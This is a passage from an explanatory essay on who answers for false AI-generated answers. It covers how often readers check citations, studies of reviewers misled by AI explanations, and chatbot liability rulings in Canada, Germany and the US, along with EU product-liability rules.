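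Still, a team that answers questions has a similar structure, and copying the successful arrangement would take little effort. One agent would be responsible for the whole answer and could change any part of it. It would work from a written standard, with rules such as "make no causal claim without a study that estimates the effect". The human answer owner would approve the standard and check whether the agent follows it.

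### How often readers open the sources

Readers could catch some of the remaining errors by checking the sources, but few open them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked a source in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusted for query type and differences between users and found that people still clicked less on pages with summaries.

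The 1% figure is approximate because the Pew researchers collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, when the summaries may have changed, and counted only the first three sources in each. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). Even if the true figure were several times higher, most summaries would go unchecked. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults reported reading them.

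In an experiment with 37,561 Washington Post readers in late 2024, Lee and colleagues found that showing an AI answer above the newspaper's search results raised the share of searches followed by a click on a cited article by 14 percentage points. But these people had come to the site to read, so many of the clicks were probably not attempts to check the answer.

People asked to judge accuracy may not open the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students were asked to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. They engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%.

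People describe themselves as more careful than this. In a US survey from May 2025, about 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they do it at least some of the time (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Both findings can be true, because someone who checks one answer in fifty does so "some of the time", and many people compare an answer with another website instead of opening its citations.

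Citations can make readers less careful. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which adding links increased trust in the answers even when the links were wrong or invented. A company should offer citations, but it shouldn't count on readers to find errors in the answers.

### Reviewers who defer to the system

Paid reviewers open the evidence, but an AI's opinion can still mislead them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group received the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third an explanation from a second AI. The last two columns below are approximate because they are derived from the paper's average accuracy and acceptance rates.

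| What reviewers received | Seconds per answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 40% |

Reviewers worked faster with the explanations, but they missed more than half of the wrong answers and were about as confident as the other groups. The test probably exaggerates the danger of a good verifier, because the researchers told participants that the second AI would check the answers but had instructed it to justify every answer, even the wrong ones. A real verifier would reject many wrong answers. The result still shows what happens when a verifier is wrong and a person reads its reasons.

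Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

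Reviewers who miss errors also need to check a larger sample. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. At that rate, reviewers would need to check 900 to 1,200 claims, instead of 300, for a 95% chance of noticing a fault that affects 1% of claims.

A review in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports that general warnings that an AI can make mistakes have had weak and mixed effects. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising. For example, reviewers of the Springfield system could learn that it often treats half-year figures as annual ones.

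Another remedy is to hide the system's answer from reviewers at first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied questions on which an AI had low confidence. People who saw the model's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not, but people who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. A reviewer could receive the user's question and the statistics office's table, write down Springfield's rate, and only then see the system's 4.1%. This takes longer than approving a finished answer, so it suits the sample of serious claims better than routine checks. The company can also add known errors to the sample to measure how many its reviewers catch, though *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones.

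## Who is legally answerable for a false answer

When a false answer gets past every check and damages someone's finances or reputation, a court may have to decide who is legally responsible. Courts have so far focused mostly on the company that presented the answer to the public, and have shown little interest in whether the error came from the query step, the retriever or the writer.

### Chatbots on a company's own website

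In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page saying that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the refund.

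In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer C\$812.02, including C\$650.88 in damages, over a false claim by its chatbot. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but the tribunal answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. A link to the correct source therefore did not excuse the false claim beside it.

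The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires the customer to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. An operator with good checks might avoid liability by showing that it wasn't careless. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision is a poor guide to how much care would have been enough. Other courts also don't have to follow it.

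The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, heard a much fuller defence in a case it decided on 12 May 2026. The plaintiff, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment. A cosmetic clinic's chatbot had answered questions about the two doctors who run the clinic, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. It described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in "aesthetic medicine", then in "aesthetic treatments". Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and the last two specialist titles don't exist.

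The clinic argued in its defence that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it using only the clinic's own texts, which contained no false claims about the doctors' titles. The clinic also said that the chatbot worked autonomously, so nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the error. On this account, the false claim came from the generator, not the knowledge store.

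The court held that the clinic was liable even if all this was true. It regarded the chatbot as a technical means by which the clinic communicated with patients, not as a third party, and held the clinic responsible for its contractor as well. The clinic plainly had enough control, because after the complaint it easily fixed the problem. It added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that suppressed the word in replies. (The filter presumably blocks true answers too, and the clinic had advertised other doctors who did hold specialist titles.)

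The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and to pay €260 for the association's warning letter. It also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets the Canadian and German cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

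### Answers built from other people's pages

A search company has a better excuse than a clinic because it doesn't control the pages it draws on. German courts had accepted this excuse for ordinary search results, where the company has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I refused to extend that protection to Google's AI Overviews.

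The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns two related publishing companies. When someone searched for the name of the companies' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview answered yes and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about another business and didn't mention the publishers.

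The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they presented the results in their own words and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have compared the overviews with those pages without contacting anyone. Google argued that users could check the links themselves, but the court compared the overviews to a newspaper's front page. A newspaper can be liable for a false front-page statement that is complete in itself, even if further reading would correct it. The court added that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the linked sites had never made the claims.

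Whether a source supports a claim therefore has some legal weight, but it is unclear how much. If an overview accurately summarised a false page, Google could argue that the falsehood came from the page, and the publishers could reply that the wording and structure were still Google's. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) comments that the court applied an unusual theory of liability to an ordinary falsehood.

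The ruling is an interim injunction, and the court rejected part of the publishers' request. It didn't decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained by email and through Google's online form. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Both German courts ordered a company to stop, and neither awarded damages for lost business. An order to stop is easier to obtain than damages because the Munich order didn't depend on fault.

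### What people at the company knew

In the United States, a company's liability for defaming a public figure depends on what people at the company knew. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, this has to be true of the individuals responsible for the publication.

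On 24 July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The judge didn't find Google liable, because at this stage Delaware courts accept the plaintiff's allegations and ask only whether success is possible. The court also didn't decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can. The case can now go to discovery, in which each side has to produce evidence.

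Starbuck's most useful allegation is that Google's legal department received two written notices from him, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the notices identified the falsehoods and the responsible people did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice. Google objected that its lawyers aren't the engineers responsible for the outputs. The court left that question for later, noting that creating and managing such tools is a team effort.

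The court also accepted, for now, two statements that Google's AI allegedly made about itself: that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses the bias theory, which the judge called "sensational". Neither statement is good evidence. A language model can't count its past users unless a tool gives it the records, and a precise figure without a source is a typical hallucination. Google's logs would show much more reliably how many people received the claims.

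Google relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in Georgia in 2025. The evidence there showed that the user had received warnings about errors, and the plaintiff had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. The Delaware court replied that *Walters* had been decided after discovery, and that it couldn't yet tell which warnings Google's users had seen.

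### Product liability for software and its components

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to the engineers' division. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The Directive covers software, and its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

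The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* adds that this liability can be joint and several, so the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them without working out how much each component contributed. If somebody connects a defective component outside the control of the product's manufacturer, the component's maker is liable. A supply of data can also be a component. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives the example of the traffic data that a navigation system receives.

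However, the Directive will help few people who receive a false answer. It covers death, injury (including psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. It would not cover Moffatt's overpaid fare or the publishers' damaged reputation. The preamble also states that information is not a product. If a medical chatbot recommends ten times the right dose and a patient is injured, her lawyer will argue that the software was defective, the company will argue that information harmed her, and the courts will have to decide.

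The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as Jones Day's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* notes, and member states must change their national laws by the same day. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third had published draft bills. In a country that misses the deadline, injured people may have to rely on the old rules for a while, since a directive doesn't normally bind private companies until national law adopts it. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims for financial loss still depend mainly on each country's own law.

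### The comparison with credit reports

James Andrews, a professor of business administration, proposes a different model in The Regulatory Review's *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability*. Before 1970, US credit bureaus defended themselves against complaints about false reports much as Google does now. Courts often accepted their arguments that they were passive compilers, that no one had relied on the reports, and that they couldn't verify their sources.

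Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which required bureaus to use reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, to disclose their sources, and to reinvestigate disputed items or delete them. But many errors came from furnishers, the lenders and others who supplied the data. In 1996, Congress required furnishers to investigate disputes too, and to pass corrections through the system. Andrews draws three principles from this history: duties fall on whoever can verify the information, data should be traceable from origin to output, and if no accountable source exists, whoever aggregates the information is responsible.

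In the Springfield example, the statistics office is like a furnisher. It can verify the unemployment rate and has to correct errors in its table. The company can verify that its copy is current and that its query asked for the right city and year. No furnisher vouches for the claim that a battery plant lowered unemployment, so the company would be responsible if it published that claim. The Munich court reasoned similarly when it considered what Google could check and who else the publishers could have sued.

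The comparison with credit bureaus is imperfect because a bureau can delete a disputed entry from a person's file, while a generator can produce the same accusation again from its weights, or a new one. Starbuck's complaint lists false claims that range from a restraining order to a shooting, so deleting one record wouldn't have stopped them. A duty to reinvestigate would have to cover other claims about the person as well as the disputed sentence. For example, the company could limit answers about that person to vetted records until it had resolved the dispute.

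The Act's other weakness is constitutional. It lets people sue without proving malice, which is partly why Andrews likes it, but the First Amendment requires public figures to prove actual malice in defamation suits, and Congress can't remove that requirement by statute. A duty to investigate complaints seems more likely to survive a challenge than a duty to pay for every false statement.

### The cost to small companies

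Andrews reports that credit bureaus adapted to the Act without the disruption critics had predicted. But their business was collecting data, which isn't true of a clinic or shop that rents a chatbot. Such a business can't inspect the model's weights or test the model on thousands of questions. If it is liable for everything the chatbot produces, it may not offer one, while large competitors can afford the testing and the lawyers.

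The Hamm court partly addressed this objection. It held that the clinic would have lost even under a more lenient standard, which asks what precautions were possible and reasonable given the danger, the importance of the interests at stake and the cost of prevention. Patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, the clinic knew the answer, and the error was easy to fix. A small company can reasonably be expected to give correct information about its own prices, policies and staff. It can't verify everything a general-purpose model might write about medicine, but it can restrict the chatbot to the company's records and bookings. That makes the chatbot less useful, which seems acceptable where a wrong answer could lead someone to choose the wrong surgeon.

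Too many internal controls can also reduce oversight. The artificialimpact newsletter article *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* warns that if every model needs five sign-offs, employees will use unapproved tools that nobody oversees. It recommends a named owner for every system, but full reviews only for those whose errors reach customers or affect real decisions.

### Contracts, disclaimers and verifiers as shields

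A company can try to pass its losses to a supplier by contract. Suppose it has to pay a user \$50,000 for a false answer, and its contract with the model's developer limits claims to one year's fees of \$6,000. The company bears at least \$44,000 even if the generator alone caused the error. It might not recover even the \$6,000 unless it can show from its provenance records that the developer's component failed. The clinic in Hamm maintained that nobody could identify the cause of its chatbot's error. If that was true, a claim against its contractor would have been difficult.

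The Product Liability Directive allows a manufacturer to waive by contract its right to recover money from a small or very small maker of a software component. This protects start-ups but leaves the loss with the final manufacturer. These contracts do not limit the injured person's claim. The publishers in Munich, for instance, had never agreed to any terms between Google and its suppliers. Insurance, like these contracts, affects who pays but does not correct the false answer.

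Disclaimers helped OpenAI in Georgia, but both German courts rejected the argument that users know AI makes mistakes. The Hamm court said the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected patients to distrust the answers. Similarly, the Munich court said overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

A company might also buy a verifier mainly to have evidence to present in court. Where liability depends on carelessness, evidence of checking is relevant, and it should be, or companies would have less reason to check. But a company that wants only legal protection may prefer a verifier that approves nearly everything to a good one, because it costs little and rarely delays an answer. A court should therefore ask how many false claims of the relevant kind the verifier catches, who measured this, and what the company did when users reported errors.

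The actual-malice rule might discourage a company from checking its system's answers at all. If a verifier flags an accusation as unsupported and the company publishes it anyway, the plaintiff could use the log to help prove that somebody knew it was unsupported. A duty to investigate complaints, like the one credit bureaus have, would make ignorance less useful as a defence.
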